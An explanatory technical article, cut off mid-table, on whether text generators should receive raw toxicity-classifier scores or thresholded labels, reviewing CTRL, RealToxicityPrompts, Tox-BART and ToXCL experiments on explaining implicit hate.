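# Giving a text generator toxicity labels instead of raw toxicity scores, and choosing the threshold

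## How a classifier's score can reach a text generator

A toxicity classifier is a model that reads a piece of text and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how likely people are to judge the text toxic. Publishers use these classifiers to moderate comments, and researchers have since connected them to text generators, the language models that write replies, explanations and stories. A generator can receive either the number itself (the raw score) or a label such as THREAT or NOT_THREAT, which depends on whether the score passes a threshold chosen by a developer. The label is simpler but contains less information. Whether the simplicity is worth the lost information depends on what the score means and how it gets into the generator.

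### What the number means

The best-known classifier is Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered for free since 2017. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. The service returns a toxicity score, plus separate scores for severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit language. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) identifies 241 papers that use or study it. The service will end on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

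The scores start as ratings by people. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, released nearly two million human-rated comments, now known as the Civil Comments dataset. Between 3 and 10 people rated each comment, except for some that had far more raters, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*. Each comment has a value for each of seven attributes, equal to the fraction of raters who assigned that attribute, according to the dataset description from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. If 6 raters out of 10 call a comment a threat, its threat value is 0.6.

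A classifier can learn these fractions directly. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained one this way in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, using the standard cross-entropy loss. If q is the fraction of annotators who objected to a comment and s is the classifier's score, the loss on that comment is −q log s − (1 − q) log(1 − s), which is smallest when s equals q. The classifier doesn't have the votes for new text, so the best it can do is return the average fraction for similar texts. A score of 0.6 therefore predicts that about 60% of annotators would object.

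The score from this procedure reflects how many raters would call a text toxic, not how bad the text is. A mild insult that everyone recognises should score near 1, while a veiled death threat that half the raters miss should score near 0.5. Welbl and colleagues make the same point about Perspective, that a text scored 0.7 is no more severe than one scored 0.5 and the classifier is only more certain about it. Perspective's documentation, as quoted by a user in a GitHub discussion, explains a score of 0.8 as 8 out of 10 people perceiving the comment as toxic. So a developer who raises a threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 selects text that more raters agree is toxic, which may or may not be worse text.

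Researchers disagree about how well real scores fit this reading. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, treat Perspective's score as a probability because Jigsaw adjusted it to match observed frequencies. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw made the adjustment on a set that was half toxic, unlike any real stream of comments, and they deny that the score tracks annotator agreement. Individual ratings also vary. In the survey behind *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), 85% of comments drew some disagreement, and participants who all found a comment toxic could still differ over whether it was a threat or an insult, so a separate threat score is less reliable than its two decimal places suggest.

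### Conditioning a generator

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, draws one, appends it to the text and starts again. Let x be the input, y the output and c some extra signal, here the label or the score. The probability of the whole output is the product of the steps:

p(y | x, c) = p(y₁ | x, c) · p(y₂ | y₁, x, c) · … · p(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, x, c)

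Making the output depend on c in this way is called conditioning. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) showed that very simple signals can change the output a great deal. They trained a model of 1.63 billion parameters at Salesforce on 140 GB of text, and put a control code in front of every training sequence to name its source, such as Wikipedia, Reviews or Horror. Given the opening "A knife" and the Horror code, the model wrote a scene with a stabbing and a giant spider. With the Reviews code, it continued the same opening as a four-star product review.

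CTRL is trained to predict the next token, with the control code as additional context. The training objective has no term that rewards following the code. The model learns to use the code because knowing a text's source makes the next token easier to predict. Toxicity labels should work the same way, so a label can steer the output only as far as it helped with prediction during training. The model can learn little from a label that nearly every training text shares, or from one that repeats what the text already makes obvious.

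### Six forms for the signal

A classifier might score the invented post "Better not walk home alone tonight" at 0.71 for toxicity, 0.20 for insult and 0.62 for threat. These scores can reach a text generator in at least six forms.

| Form | What the generator receives |
|---|---|
| Special token | The post and THREAT, a new item in the vocabulary |
| Ordinary words | The post and "this post is threatening" |
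| Bin | The post and "threat level 4 of 5" (scores from 0.6 to 0.8) |
| Number as text | The post and "threat: 0.62" |
| Score vector | The post, with (0.71, 0.20, 0.62) converted into the model's internal numbers |
| Score during decoding | The post alone, while a classifier rates candidate next words |

A model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, which it learns in pretraining. A special token is added after pretraining, so its meaning must come entirely from the fine-tuning data. *Tox-BART* (Yadav, Masud and colleagues, 2024) uses special tokens in a system that explains implicit hate. Ordinary words already have meaningful embeddings, and *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2021) makes use of this by building control codes from topic names. After training on three topics, its system could steer text towards new topics given only their names.

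Bins keep more of the score than a yes-or-no label does, but they require several thresholds instead of one. They also fill unevenly. When Gehman and colleagues scored the documents in OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, only 2.1% reached 0.5. With five bins of equal width, the upper ones would be almost empty, so the model would see few examples of them. A developer can instead divide the texts by rank so that each bin holds the same number, but then a bin no longer stands for a fixed range of scores.

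Writing the score out as text avoids having to divide it into labels. But a language model receives "0.62" as a short string of characters, perhaps split into "0", "." and "62", and has to learn from examples that it is close to 0.59 and far from 0.06. Any exact value will also be rare in the training data. CTRL, an early model that could take a number in its prompt, wrote praise for a product when given "Rating: 5.0" and complaints when given "Rating: 1.0". Star ratings take only five values, though, so they are effectively five labels, and this result is little evidence of how a model would handle a continuous score.

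A score vector preserves the order of the scores and the distances between them. A learned matrix turns the three scores into a vector as wide as the model's own representations (768 numbers in the BART model that Yadav and colleagues used), and the system combines it with the representation of the post. Scores of 0.62 and 0.61 therefore produce similar vectors even before training. However, this method adds new parameters and a kind of input that was absent from pretraining. A vector can also encode labels instead of raw scores. Gehman and colleagues tried a method called vocabulary shifting, which feeds a two-number code for toxic or non-toxic through a learned matrix and adds the result to the model's scores for every possible next token. They trained the matrix on yes-or-no labels, which had already lost the classifier's finer gradations.

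In the last form, the classifier's score adjusts the generator's word probabilities but is never an input to the generator. Suppose the generator is writing a reply to the post and gives "sorry" a probability of 0.2 as the next word and "pathetic" 0.3. A classifier estimates that the reply has a 0.9 chance of being non-toxic with the first word and 0.1 with the second. Krause and colleagues describe a general method that multiplies the generator's probability for each word by the classifier's probability raised to a power ω, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. With ω = 1, the products are 0.18 and 0.03, so "sorry" is now six times as likely as "pathetic". With ω = 2, it is 54 times as likely. The developer has to choose ω, which sets the strength of the adjustment, but doesn't strictly need a threshold.

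### Labelling the input and controlling the output

The first five forms can be used for either input labelling or output control. In input labelling, c describes the text given to the generator. The THREAT token after the example post would help a system explain to a moderator what is wrong with the post. In output control, c specifies a property of the text to be written, so THREAT would be an instruction to write a threat. Output control systems usually learn from conditional training, in which each text follows a label that describes it. The user later supplies a label, and the model continues with text of that kind. Scoring candidate words during decoding is also output control, because the classifier scores the reply and never the post.

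Evidence about input labelling may not apply to output control, or vice versa. An input label summarizes text that the generator can already read, so it may add very little, and if the label is wrong, the generator still has the text as evidence against it. In output control, the text doesn't exist yet, and the label may be the only information about what the user wants. The threshold also has a different role. It determines which posts get flagged in input labelling, but in output control it determines which training texts count as non-toxic, and therefore what kind of text the model learns to produce when a user asks for non-toxic text.

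### Measuring the result

RealToxicityPrompts is the standard test for output control. Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from OpenWebText, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and cut each one in half. The first half is the prompt, which a model has to continue. About 22,000 of the prompts score 0.5 or more on their own and count as toxic.

The model writes 25 continuations of each prompt, and Perspective scores them all. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more. Both measures depend on the worst continuation, so a prompt with 24 harmless continuations and one scoring 0.8 counts as 0.8 on the first and as a failure on the second. Both can therefore be alarmingly high even when toxic continuations are rare. GPT-2, the small OpenAI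 model in these experiments, has a toxicity probability of 0.48 on non-toxic prompts. If every continuation were equally likely to be toxic, a risk of about 2.6% each would be enough to produce that figure. With 10 continuations, the same risk would give only 0.23, so results are comparable only when the number of continuations is the same.

The benchmark paper also contains an early test of toxicity labels. Gehman and colleagues added a toxic and a non-toxic token to GPT-2's vocabulary, put the matching one in front of each of roughly 150,000 randomly chosen documents, and trained the model further. At generation time they put the non-toxic token before every prompt. This lowered the toxicity probability slightly, from 0.48 to 0.44 on non-toxic prompts, from 0.88 to 0.84 on toxic prompts, and from 0.33 to 0.26 with no prompt. Further training on only the least toxic 2% of documents, without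 labels, lowered the probability on non-toxic prompts to 0.23.

This result counts only against this particular label on this data, because the comparison was uneven. If the tokens followed the paper's usual threshold of 0.5, about 98% of documents carried the non-toxic token. That token would have meant little more than "ordinary web text", which GPT-2 was already writing, whereas the rival method trained on documents with an average score of 0.021. The experiment also didn't test raw scores, so it doesn't show whether they would have done better.

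The same classifier often labels the training data and grades the output, as it did here, so its mistakes can be counted as successes. Toxicity figures from different years also can't be compared directly, because the classifier changes. Hartmann and colleagues cite a rescoring of the benchmark with a later version of Perspective that moved around 10,000 prompts from toxic to non-toxic.

A model could avoid toxicity by writing gibberish, so experiments usually also report perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average of −log p over the tokens of a text, where p is the probability a model gave each token. A perplexity of 18 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely tokens. Gehman and colleagues measured perplexity on held-out web text, where the label tokens raised it slightly, from 18.04 to 18.91. Other researchers have a second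 model compute the perplexity of the generated text itself. Lower is usually better, though dull and repetitive text also scores low.

Systems that explain posts need different measures, ones that assess whether the explanation is right. Researchers compare the system's explanation with one that a person wrote. For example, the human version might be "the writer threatens the reader" and the system's "the author menaces the reader". BLEU counts the runs of one to four words in the output that also occur in the human version, and penalises output that is too short. The longest shared run here is "the reader". ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Here that is "the … the reader", three words of five, which gives a score of 0.6. BERTScore compares embeddings instead of spellings, so it also gives credit for "author" and "menaces".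 However, Yadav and colleagues found that vague explanations score well on BERTScore when their general terms are close in meaning to the specific ones in the human version.

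## Tox-BART: six yes-or-no tokens for explaining implicit hate

Tox-BART writes out the stereotype that a hateful post implies. Its input is the post followed by six yes-or-no tokens (THREAT or NOT_THREAT, INSULT or NOT_INSULT, and so on). Yadav and colleagues also tried raw scores, ordinary words, three thresholds and deliberately wrong labels, which makes this an unusually informative test of input labelling. The evidence that the tokens help is not strong. They improved the explanations on one dataset and made them worse on another, and wrong labels often did about as well as right ones.

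### Writing out what a post implies

Implicit hate disparages a group through hints, irony or coded terms instead of slurs. Most people who hear "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women" infer that women are less qualified, although no single word is offensive. Sap, Gabriel and colleagues (2019) give this example in *Social Bias Frames* and propose that models put the inference into words. Moderators could then check the reason for a flag as well as the flag itself. In *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) suggest also showing people the implied meaning of their own post before they publish it.

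A toxicity score is a poor substitute for such an explanation. *BiasX* (2023), which proposes helping moderators with written explanations, cites psychological work to argue that classifier confidence scores are of limited use to people. The hope behind Tox-BART is that a toxicity score might still help a model write an explanation that is more useful to moderators.

Sap and colleagues collected the larger of the two datasets, the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC). It has 44,671 posts, drawn in roughly equal parts from Reddit (mostly forums for offensive jokes), Twitter, and hate communities such as Stormfront. Three crowdworkers marked whether each post was offensive, whether the offence was intended, and whether the post was lewd. Only workers who found a post potentially offensive were asked whether it targeted a group. If they said it did, they named the group and wrote two to four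 stereotypes in short forms such as "women are …". Workers called the post offensive in 44.8% of annotations, so a large share of annotations contain no stereotype. For those posts, the correct explanation is an empty string, which greatly affects the scores.

ElSherief and colleagues built the smaller dataset, LatentHatred, from the Twitter accounts of American hate groups. They started with 4.7 million tweets from 2015 to 2017 and used a classifier and lists of slurs and swear words to remove the openly hateful ones. After several rounds of human labelling and some additions from other datasets, they had 6,346 implicitly hateful tweets, each with a target group and an implied statement in an annotator's own words. Only 3.2% of the hateful posts in LatentHatred contain an expletive, compared with 28.5% in SBIC.

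Implicit hate is hard for a toxicity classifier to detect. On the tweets in ElSherief and colleagues' dataset, Perspective API distinguished implicit hate from harmless posts with 63.7% accuracy, while a model they trained on such tweets reached 78.3%. A classifier trained on ordinary comments would probably give many LatentHatred posts the same six labels, all NOT.

Scores on the two datasets also aren't directly comparable. Each output is compared with every human explanation of the post and only the best match counts, so posts with more explanations tend to get higher scores. ElSherief and colleagues had two explanations for each tweet, and the same GPT-2 outputs scored a BLEU of 58.9 averaged over both explanations and 75.3 with the better one. (BLEU and the other measures here run from 0 to 100.) Later researchers used an average of 3.72 annotations per test post on SBIC and only one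 on LatentHatred, so a higher score on SBIC doesn't mean better explanations.

### Earlier systems

Yes-or-no tokens were part of this task from the start. Sap and colleagues added two tokens to GPT-2's vocabulary for each of five questions, such as whether the post was offensive. They trained the model to continue a post with the answers, then the target group, then the stereotype, so the explanation depended on the model's own labels. These labels were fairly accurate, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 78.8 on offensiveness, but the explanations were often generic. Given a joke that relied on the idea that black men should be good at basketball, the model wrote a crude insult about black people in general.

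Sridhar and Yang (2022), in *Explaining Toxic Text via Knowledge Enhanced Text Generation*, tried to make the explanations more specific by giving the model background knowledge. Their system, MixGEN, is built on BART, a model with an encoder that turns the input into vectors and a decoder that writes the output from them. It draws on three kinds of knowledge:

- **Classifiers.** BERT models, trained to answer SBIC's questions about offence, intent, lewdness and targeting, pass on their attention weights. These indicate which words in the post mattered for the classification.
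- **Facts.** The system looks up the post's nouns, verbs and adjectives in ConceptNet, a database of about 34 million everyday facts, and appends up to 25 of the most relevant ones to the post.
- **Completions.** GPT-2 finishes sentences about the target group, such as "The … were known for". A BART model learns to produce these completions before it learns to write explanations.

Six models, two for each kind of knowledge, each write an explanation of the post. A final BART model reads all six explanations and writes its own. On SBIC, this scored a BLEU of 69.6, compared with 50.5 for BART with no added knowledge. On LatentHatred, the score rose only from 46.0 to 46.7.

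The classifier is the part of MixGEN most similar to Tox-BART, and it did well on only one dataset. With attention weights from the classifier for group targeting, BART reached 63.7 on SBIC but fell to 40.4 on LatentHatred. Sridhar and Yang attribute the drop to LatentHatred lacking the annotations these classifiers need. Tox-BART later had the reverse pattern, with a loss on SBIC and a gain on LatentHatred.

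### From six scores to six tokens

Yadav and colleagues suspected that general facts about the world do little to explain hate, so they looked for a signal more closely related to it. They fine-tuned BERT on the nearly two million rated comments that Borkan and colleagues had released, training it to score six attributes: toxicity, severe toxicity, obscenity, threat, insult and identity attack. Training minimises the squared difference between each score and the fraction of raters who assigned the attribute, so these scores too predict what share of raters would assign it.

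The typical error (the root mean square) on held-out comments was 0.069. Most comments have values near zero for attributes such as threat, and these are easy to predict, which lowers the overall error. Errors are probably larger on contested posts, whose scores lie near the threshold.

Next, the system cuts each score at a threshold λ. A score below λ becomes a NOT token and any other score becomes the positive token. Suppose someone posts "They always find the money for phones, don't they?" about refugees, and the classifier returns these invented scores:

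| Attribute | Score | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.64 | TOXIC | TOXIC | TOXIC |
| Severe toxicity | 0.03 | NOT_SEVERE_TOXIC | NOT_SEVERE_TOXIC | NOT_SEVERE_TOXIC |
| Obscenity | 0.02 | NOT_OBSCENE | NOT_OBSCENE | NOT_OBSCENE |
| Threat | 0.05 | NOT_THREAT | NOT_THREAT | NOT_THREAT |
| Insult | 0.41 | INSULT | NOT_INSULT | NOT_INSULT |
| Identity attack | 0.55 | IDENTITY_ATTACK | IDENTITY_ATTACK | NOT_IDENTITY_ATTACK |

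The system appends the six tokens to the post, with a separator between them, and BART learns to generate the human-written explanation from this input. Here that explanation might be "refugees are not really poor". At the default threshold of 0.5, the labels mark the post as toxic and as an attack on a group. At 0.6, they no longer indicate that it concerns a group, although every explanation has to name one. At 0.3, they also mark the post as insulting. The other three scores are too low for any threshold in this range to change their labels.

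Yadav and colleagues give two reasons for preferring tokens to numbers. One is that a bare number doesn't indicate what it measures. If the input ends in 0.55, nothing connects the value to identity attacks. But a developer could fix this by writing "identity attack: 0.55", and a new special token has no meaning at first either.

Their other reason is that the same sets of tokens recur, while two posts will almost never share six scores to several decimal places. Six yes-or-no tokens allow only 2⁶ = 64 combinations. SBIC has 35,933 training posts, so if the combinations were equally common, each would appear about 560 times. They're far from equally common, but the usual ones recur even more often. This is a good argument against writing scores out as digits, but a much weaker one against a score vector, because the model can generalise between nearly identical vectors. The tokens also lose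 information, since scores of 0.51 and 0.99 produce the same token, while 0.49 and 0.51 produce opposite ones.

### Help on one dataset, harm on the other

The main results compare plain BART, which sees only the post, with versions that see something extra.

| What BART receives besides the post | SBIC: BLEU | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | LatentHatred: BLEU | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
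| Nothing | 72.17 | 70.83 | 78.05 | 38.38 | 17.65 | 90.37 |
| Six toxicity tokens | 64.89 | 63.83 | 64.52 | 41.94 | 26.28 | 89.47 |
| Human annotations | 69.85 | 68.23 | 75.78 | 47.72 | 34.70 | 92.89 |
| The 20 most relevant facts | 68.41 | 66.40 | 80.37 | 47.23 | 36.26 | 92.12 |
| 20 random facts | 69.69 | 67.47 | 81.63 | 48.34 | 37.18 | 92.31 |

On SBIC, the tokens lowered BLEU by more than 7 points and BERTScore by more than 13. On LatentHatred, they raised BLEU by 3.56 and ROUGE-L by 8.63, although BERTScore fell slightly. If the labels worked through their meaning, one would expect them to help more on SBIC. It contains more open profanity, which a toxicity classifier can detect, and many of its posts need no explanation, which a NOT_TOXIC token could help to signal. LatentHatred's posts went through a filter that removed the cues such a classifier relies on.

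The rows with facts suggest that the toxicity tokens may have helped on LatentHatred simply by adding text to the input, whether or not the labels were right. When Yadav and colleagues replaced the most relevant ConceptNet facts with facts drawn at random from all those about the post's words, the scores rose slightly. Even the 20 least relevant facts gave a BLEU of 47.40. So on this dataset, almost any extra text improved the explanations, by more than twice as much as the toxicity tokens did, though the reason is unknown. Yadav and colleagues tested wrong labels only on SBIC, so no experiment rules out the same effect for the tokens on LatentHatred.

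The human annotations give a rough upper bound on what labels could achieve. For SBIC, they include the target group and the workers' answers on offence, intent and lewdness. For LatentHatred, they include the target group and the type of hate, such as irony or incitement. A new post would have none of these annotations. They also reveal part of the answer, since the explanation usually names the target group. Yet on SBIC, BART scored lower with them than with no added information.

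That makes plain BART's score on SBIC look suspiciously high, and Sridhar and Yang's results add to the suspicion. Their plain BART scored 50.5 on SBIC, where Yadav and colleagues report 72.17 with the same number of training and test posts. On LatentHatred it scored 46.0, where Yadav and colleagues report 38.38. Against Sridhar and Yang's baselines, Tox-BART's tokens would have helped by 14 points on SBIC and hurt by 4 on LatentHatred. The comparison isn't exact because the two teams' models differ in size. But Sridhar and Yang used the larger one, with 406 million parameters, and it's hard to see why a larger model would score 22 points lower on SBIC and 8 points higher on LatentHatred. Whether the tokens help or hurt on each dataset depends on which baseline is right.

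### Comparison with GPT-3.5

Yadav and colleagues also compared Tox-BART with GPT-3.5, a now-outdated general-purpose model from OpenAI. They asked it to state briefly, in simple words, what stereotype each post propagated. On SBIC, GPT-3.5 scored only 37.45 on BLEU, but its BERTScore of 90.10 was higher than that of any version of Tox-BART.

Twenty people with a background in language processing or computational social science then rated both systems' explanations of 17 SBIC posts. They preferred Tox-BART on every measure. On a five-point scale, it scored 3.67 to GPT-3.5's 3.27 for specificity, and 3.47 to 2.78 for similarity to the human explanation. Raters judged that it identified the right target group 78% of the time, compared with 49% for GPT-3.5. For a joke whose punchline was that women have no rights, Tox-BART wrote "women don't have rights" and GPT-3.5 wrote "Women are not capable".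 In other cases GPT-3.5 named the group but described the post only as a racist stereotype. Yadav and colleagues suspect that its training to avoid harmful content made it vague. A separate toxicity classifier gave Tox-BART's explanations an average score of 0.89 and GPT-3.5's 0.33. They treat the higher score as better here because an explanation of a slur has to state what the slur claims.

These ratings are reasonable evidence that a small model trained on thousands of examples can beat a large one given none. They aren't evidence that toxicity tokens help, because the raters never saw plain BART's explanations. The sample was also small and not fully random. Yadav and colleagues chose the 17 posts by hand from a random shortlist, without looking at any outputs, to limit the raters' exposure to harmful material.

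### Raw scores entered by a different route

In one experiment, Yadav and colleagues gave BART the six raw toxicity scores instead of six tokens. BLEU on SBIC was 12.89 with the scores and 64.89 with the tokens. The gap may not be due to the raw scores alone, because the experiment changed more than the form of the signal.

In Tox-BART's usual setup (configuration C1), the tokens sit in the input next to the post, and BART's encoder processes everything together. In the raw-score version (C3), a learned matrix first expands the six scores to the 768 numbers that BART uses for each token. The encoder processes the result separately from the post. The system then joins the two encodings into vectors of 1,536 numbers, and a second learned matrix compresses them back to 768 for the decoder. Yadav and colleagues also sent tokens by the same route (C4) and tested a third token version that combines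 separately encoded tokens with the post in another way (C5).

| Configuration | Signal | Where it meets the post | BLEU | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Tokens | In the input | 64.89 | 63.83 | 64.52 |
| C3 | Raw scores | After encoding, through a compressing matrix | 12.89 | 17.39 | 34.06 |
| C4 | Tokens | After encoding, through a compressing matrix | 0.76 | 4.77 | 34.94 |
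| C5 | Tokens | After encoding, added by attention | 61.77 | 65.71 | 82.51 |

When tokens were fed into the model the same way as the raw scores, they did even worse, with a BLEU below 1. So the collapse came mainly from how the toxicity information was fed in. Yadav and colleagues conjecture that C3 failed because score vectors differ too much from BART's own representations, but C4 did worse without any score vectors.

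A more likely cause is the compressing matrix. BART's decoder learned in pretraining to work from the encoder's output. In C3 and C4, everything the decoder receives about the post first passes through a new matrix, which has to learn from the fine-tuning data alone how to preserve the information in the post. C5 instead computes a toxicity adjustment for each word of the post, which can be positive, negative or close to zero, and adds it to the post's encoding. This keeps the original encoding, and the quality of the explanations doesn't drop.

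C5 scored higher than the standard setup on ROUGE-L and BERTScore (by 18 points on BERTScore) and lower only on BLEU. Yadav and colleagues still treat C1 as the best configuration and suggest that C5 may be overfitting to the toxicity signal.

Comparing C3 with C4 is the closest to a fair test here, since they differ mainly in whether the signal is six numbers or six tokens. The model given raw scores did better on BLEU and ROUGE-L, and the two were almost equal on BERTScore. But both models had failed at the task, so a developer can learn very little from the ranking. It would have been more useful to write the scores as text in the same place as the tokens, but Yadav and colleagues didn't report trying this. NVIDIA researchers had already compared binned and raw scores more directly, in pretraining.

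### Ordinary words, other thresholds and wrong labels

The remaining experiments keep the tokens in the input and change one thing at a time. All are on SBIC.

| Change to Tox-BART | BLEU | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (special tokens, λ = 0.5) | 64.89 | 63.83 | 64.52 |
| Ordinary words instead of special tokens | 68.92 | 67.16 | 72.32 |
| λ = 0.3 | 63.74 | 63.47 | 61.21 |
| λ = 0.6 | 62.80 | 62.76 | 59.34 |
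| All scores set to 0 | 63.16 | 62.96 | 60.11 |
| All scores set to 1 | 62.95 | 62.82 | 59.72 |
| Random scores | 64.73 | 64.25 | 62.79 |
| "Toxic" flipped | 65.16 | 64.24 | 64.87 |
| "Severely toxic" flipped | 74.64 | 72.45 | 83.89 |
| "Obscene" flipped | 63.55 | 63.36 | 60.63 |
| "Threat" flipped | 63.90 | 63.45 | 61.85 |

Replacing the special tokens with ordinary words such as "toxic", "not insulting" and "threatful" raised all three measures, including BLEU by 4 points. This is unsurprising, since BART already has embeddings for ordinary words. But the change recovered only a little over half of the BLEU lost with the special tokens, and BART still did better with no labels.

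The threshold made little difference. Yadav and colleagues note that 0.5 was the best of the three values by a small margin, and they give no other reason for choosing it. The margin is too small to justify choosing 0.5 elsewhere. At λ = 0.6, the real labels had a lower BLEU than both labels made from random scores and the same six NOT tokens given to every post. Moving the threshold changes the input only for posts with a score between the old and new values. Yadav and colleagues don't report how many posts that was, so the test might have changed many labels or very few.

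Yadav and colleagues retrained two of Sridhar and Yang's models with the same settings and got BLEU scores 3 to 4 points higher than the published ones. They suggest hardware or random seeds as the cause. A random seed determines details such as the order of the training examples, and Sridhar and Yang trained each model with only one. Yadav and colleagues also give a single figure for each experiment and report no repeated runs. If the 3-to-4-point gap is a rough guide to how much these scores vary by chance, both threshold results could be due to chance, and so could most of the others.

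Using random toxicity scores is the most direct test of whether BART uses its labels. With λ = 0.5, a uniformly random score makes each token equally likely to be yes or no. BLEU fell by 0.16 and ROUGE-L rose by 0.42. BERTScore fell by 1.73 points, the only clear change in the expected direction. Yadav and colleagues describe these results as the expected deterioration and take them as support for using toxicity signals. But they had dismissed knowledge-graph facts because random ones worked as well as relevant ones, and the toxicity tokens barely pass that test.

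The interpretation of this result depends on whether the random scores were used during training or only at test time, which Yadav and colleagues don't state. The README of their code repository, LCS2-IIITD's *TOXBART*, lists training and test scripts for each of the five configurations, but none for the altered scores or flipped labels. If the scores were altered only at test time, replacing real labels with noise barely affected a model trained on real ones, so the model was making little use of them. If the model also trained on random labels, it had no toxicity information and still almost matched the model that did. On either reading, the content of the labels contributed very little. Most of their effect came from their presence, since adding six identical NOT tokens to every post lowered plain BART's BLEU by 9 points, and using real labels instead recovered less than 2.

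The strangest result came from flipping the "severely toxic" label, which swaps SEVERE_TOXIC and NOT_SEVERE_TOXIC on every post. BLEU rose by nearly 10 points, so the best system in Yadav and colleagues' SBIC experiments, ahead of plain BART and every version of MixGEN they trained, is the one with a deliberately false label. They call the result uncanny and propose that marking a post as extremely toxic pushes the model towards more explicit explanations. This is possible, because severe toxicity is among the rarest labels and the flip would mark nearly every post as severe. But setting all scores to 1 also marks every post as severely toxic, and BLEU then fell to 62.95. If the SEVERE_TOXIC token improves explanations by itself, it should have done so there too.

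The meaning of this result also depends on when Yadav and colleagues flipped the label. If they flipped it in both training and testing, they only swapped the names of two tokens. Both tokens are new to BART and have no meaning until it learns them, so the swap could change the results only by chance. A gain of 10 points would then mean that chance alone can move BLEU by 10 points, which is more than any other difference in the table. If they flipped the label only at test time, the model wrote better explanations when given a false label than when given the true one. The token would then have a real effect, but not the one we'd expect if the model understood the label.

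BERTScore offers a clue to what changed. It rose by 19 points with the flip, which is far too much to come from better wording. On LatentHatred, where every post has a human explanation, all the systems that Yadav and colleagues tested had BERTScores between 82 and 93, including the poor ones. On SBIC the scores spread much further, and the likely reason is the posts with no stereotype to explain. A system that invents a stereotype for such a post has nothing to match, and neither does one that writes nothing when it should have explained something. Sridhar and Yang counted both mistakes by hand in 200 SBIC posts:

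| System | Invented a stereotype | Missed a stereotype | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 45 | 8 | 71.2 |
| GPT-2 | 46 | 7 | 73.3 |
| BART with facts | 44 | 0 | 77.0 |
| BART with classifier attention | 37 | 1 | 76.5 |
| BART with GPT-2 completions | 30 | 3 | 80.0 |
| MixGEN | 24 | 4 | 80.7 |

Systems that made fewer of these mistakes had higher BERTScores, with one small exception. The score was much less closely related to how often a system named the wrong group or stereotype. If the same holds for Tox-BART, flipping "severely toxic" mainly changed how often the model wrote nothing, and the quality of what it did write may have stayed the same. GPT-3.5's score of 90.10 doesn't fit this explanation unless Yadav and colleagues scored it only on posts that had a stereotype, and they don't say whether they did.

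*BiasX* and ToXCL remove the need for the explanation model to decide whether a post needs an explanation. *BiasX* avoids empty explanations by having the system also explain why harmless posts are harmless, for instance by noting that a complaint about the weather uses profanity without prejudice. ToXCL uses a label to determine whether the post needs an explanation before the model writes one.

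## ToXCL: a label that decides whether an explanation is written

In ToXCL, a classifier's yes-or-no label determines whether a post gets an explanation at all, so a wrong label does much more harm than in Tox-BART, where the labels are extra information that BART can ignore. ToXCL's published results imply that about a third of the toxic posts in one dataset got no explanation.

Hoang, Do and colleagues (2024) designed ToXCL to fix two problems with systems that write the label and the explanation as one text. These systems can contradict themselves. Sap and colleagues' model, for example, sometimes marked a post as inoffensive and then as offensive to a group. Such systems also tend to be worse at detection than ordinary classifiers. On LatentHatred, Flan-T5 (an encoder-decoder model from Google) was 71.5% accurate when it wrote the label as text, while the classifier RoBERTa reached 80.1%.

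### How the system works

ToXCL first predicts which group a post targets. Hoang and colleagues trained a T5 model to do this on HateXplain, a dataset of Twitter and Gab posts with 19 target categories. Its F1 score was 69.8, slightly better than a BERT classifier's 68.4. The system then adds the predicted group to the start of the post as text, such as "Target: women".

Flan-T5 then labels the text and writes the explanation. Its encoder turns the text into one vector per token. A small classifier averages these vectors and returns two probabilities, p for toxic and 1 − p for non-toxic. The decoder uses the same vectors to write the explanation. Hoang and colleagues trained the classifier and decoder on a weighted sum of two losses, one for predicting the label and one for predicting the explanation's next token.

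During training, a larger classifier, RoBERTa-Large (354 million parameters), acts as a teacher. It also receives the guessed target group. Flan-T5's classifier learns to match both the teacher's probabilities and the human labels. If the teacher gives a post a toxicity probability of 0.6, that pulls the smaller classifier towards 0.6 instead of all the way to 1. So ToXCL uses raw scores in training, although only a label controls the decoder.

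Hoang and colleagues call this control the conditional decoding constraint. If the classifier labels the post non-toxic, the system outputs a single "None" token. Otherwise, the decoder writes an explanation. They don't name a threshold, but the classifier picks the more probable of the two labels, which is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5 on p.

Sap and colleagues had already tried to remove contradictions by searching for the most probable set of labels given the text their model had written. This search could change a label to fit the text, but it helped only slightly. In ToXCL, the classifier's label determines whether an explanation is written, and the decoder's text cannot change that label.

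### Results

Hoang and colleagues tested ToXCL on LatentHatred and SBIC after removing toxic posts that had no human explanation (844 from LatentHatred and 8,220 from SBIC). They included LatentHatred's non-toxic tweets, so the test also covered posts for which the system should write no explanation. Non-toxic posts make up 68% of the 3,912 evaluation posts in LatentHatred and 51% of the 3,905 in SBIC.

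The table shows how the scores changed as parts were added to Flan-T5. Detection F1 is the average of the F1 scores for toxic and non-toxic posts.

| System | LatentHatred: detection F1 | BLEU | BERTScore | SBIC: detection F1 | BLEU | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
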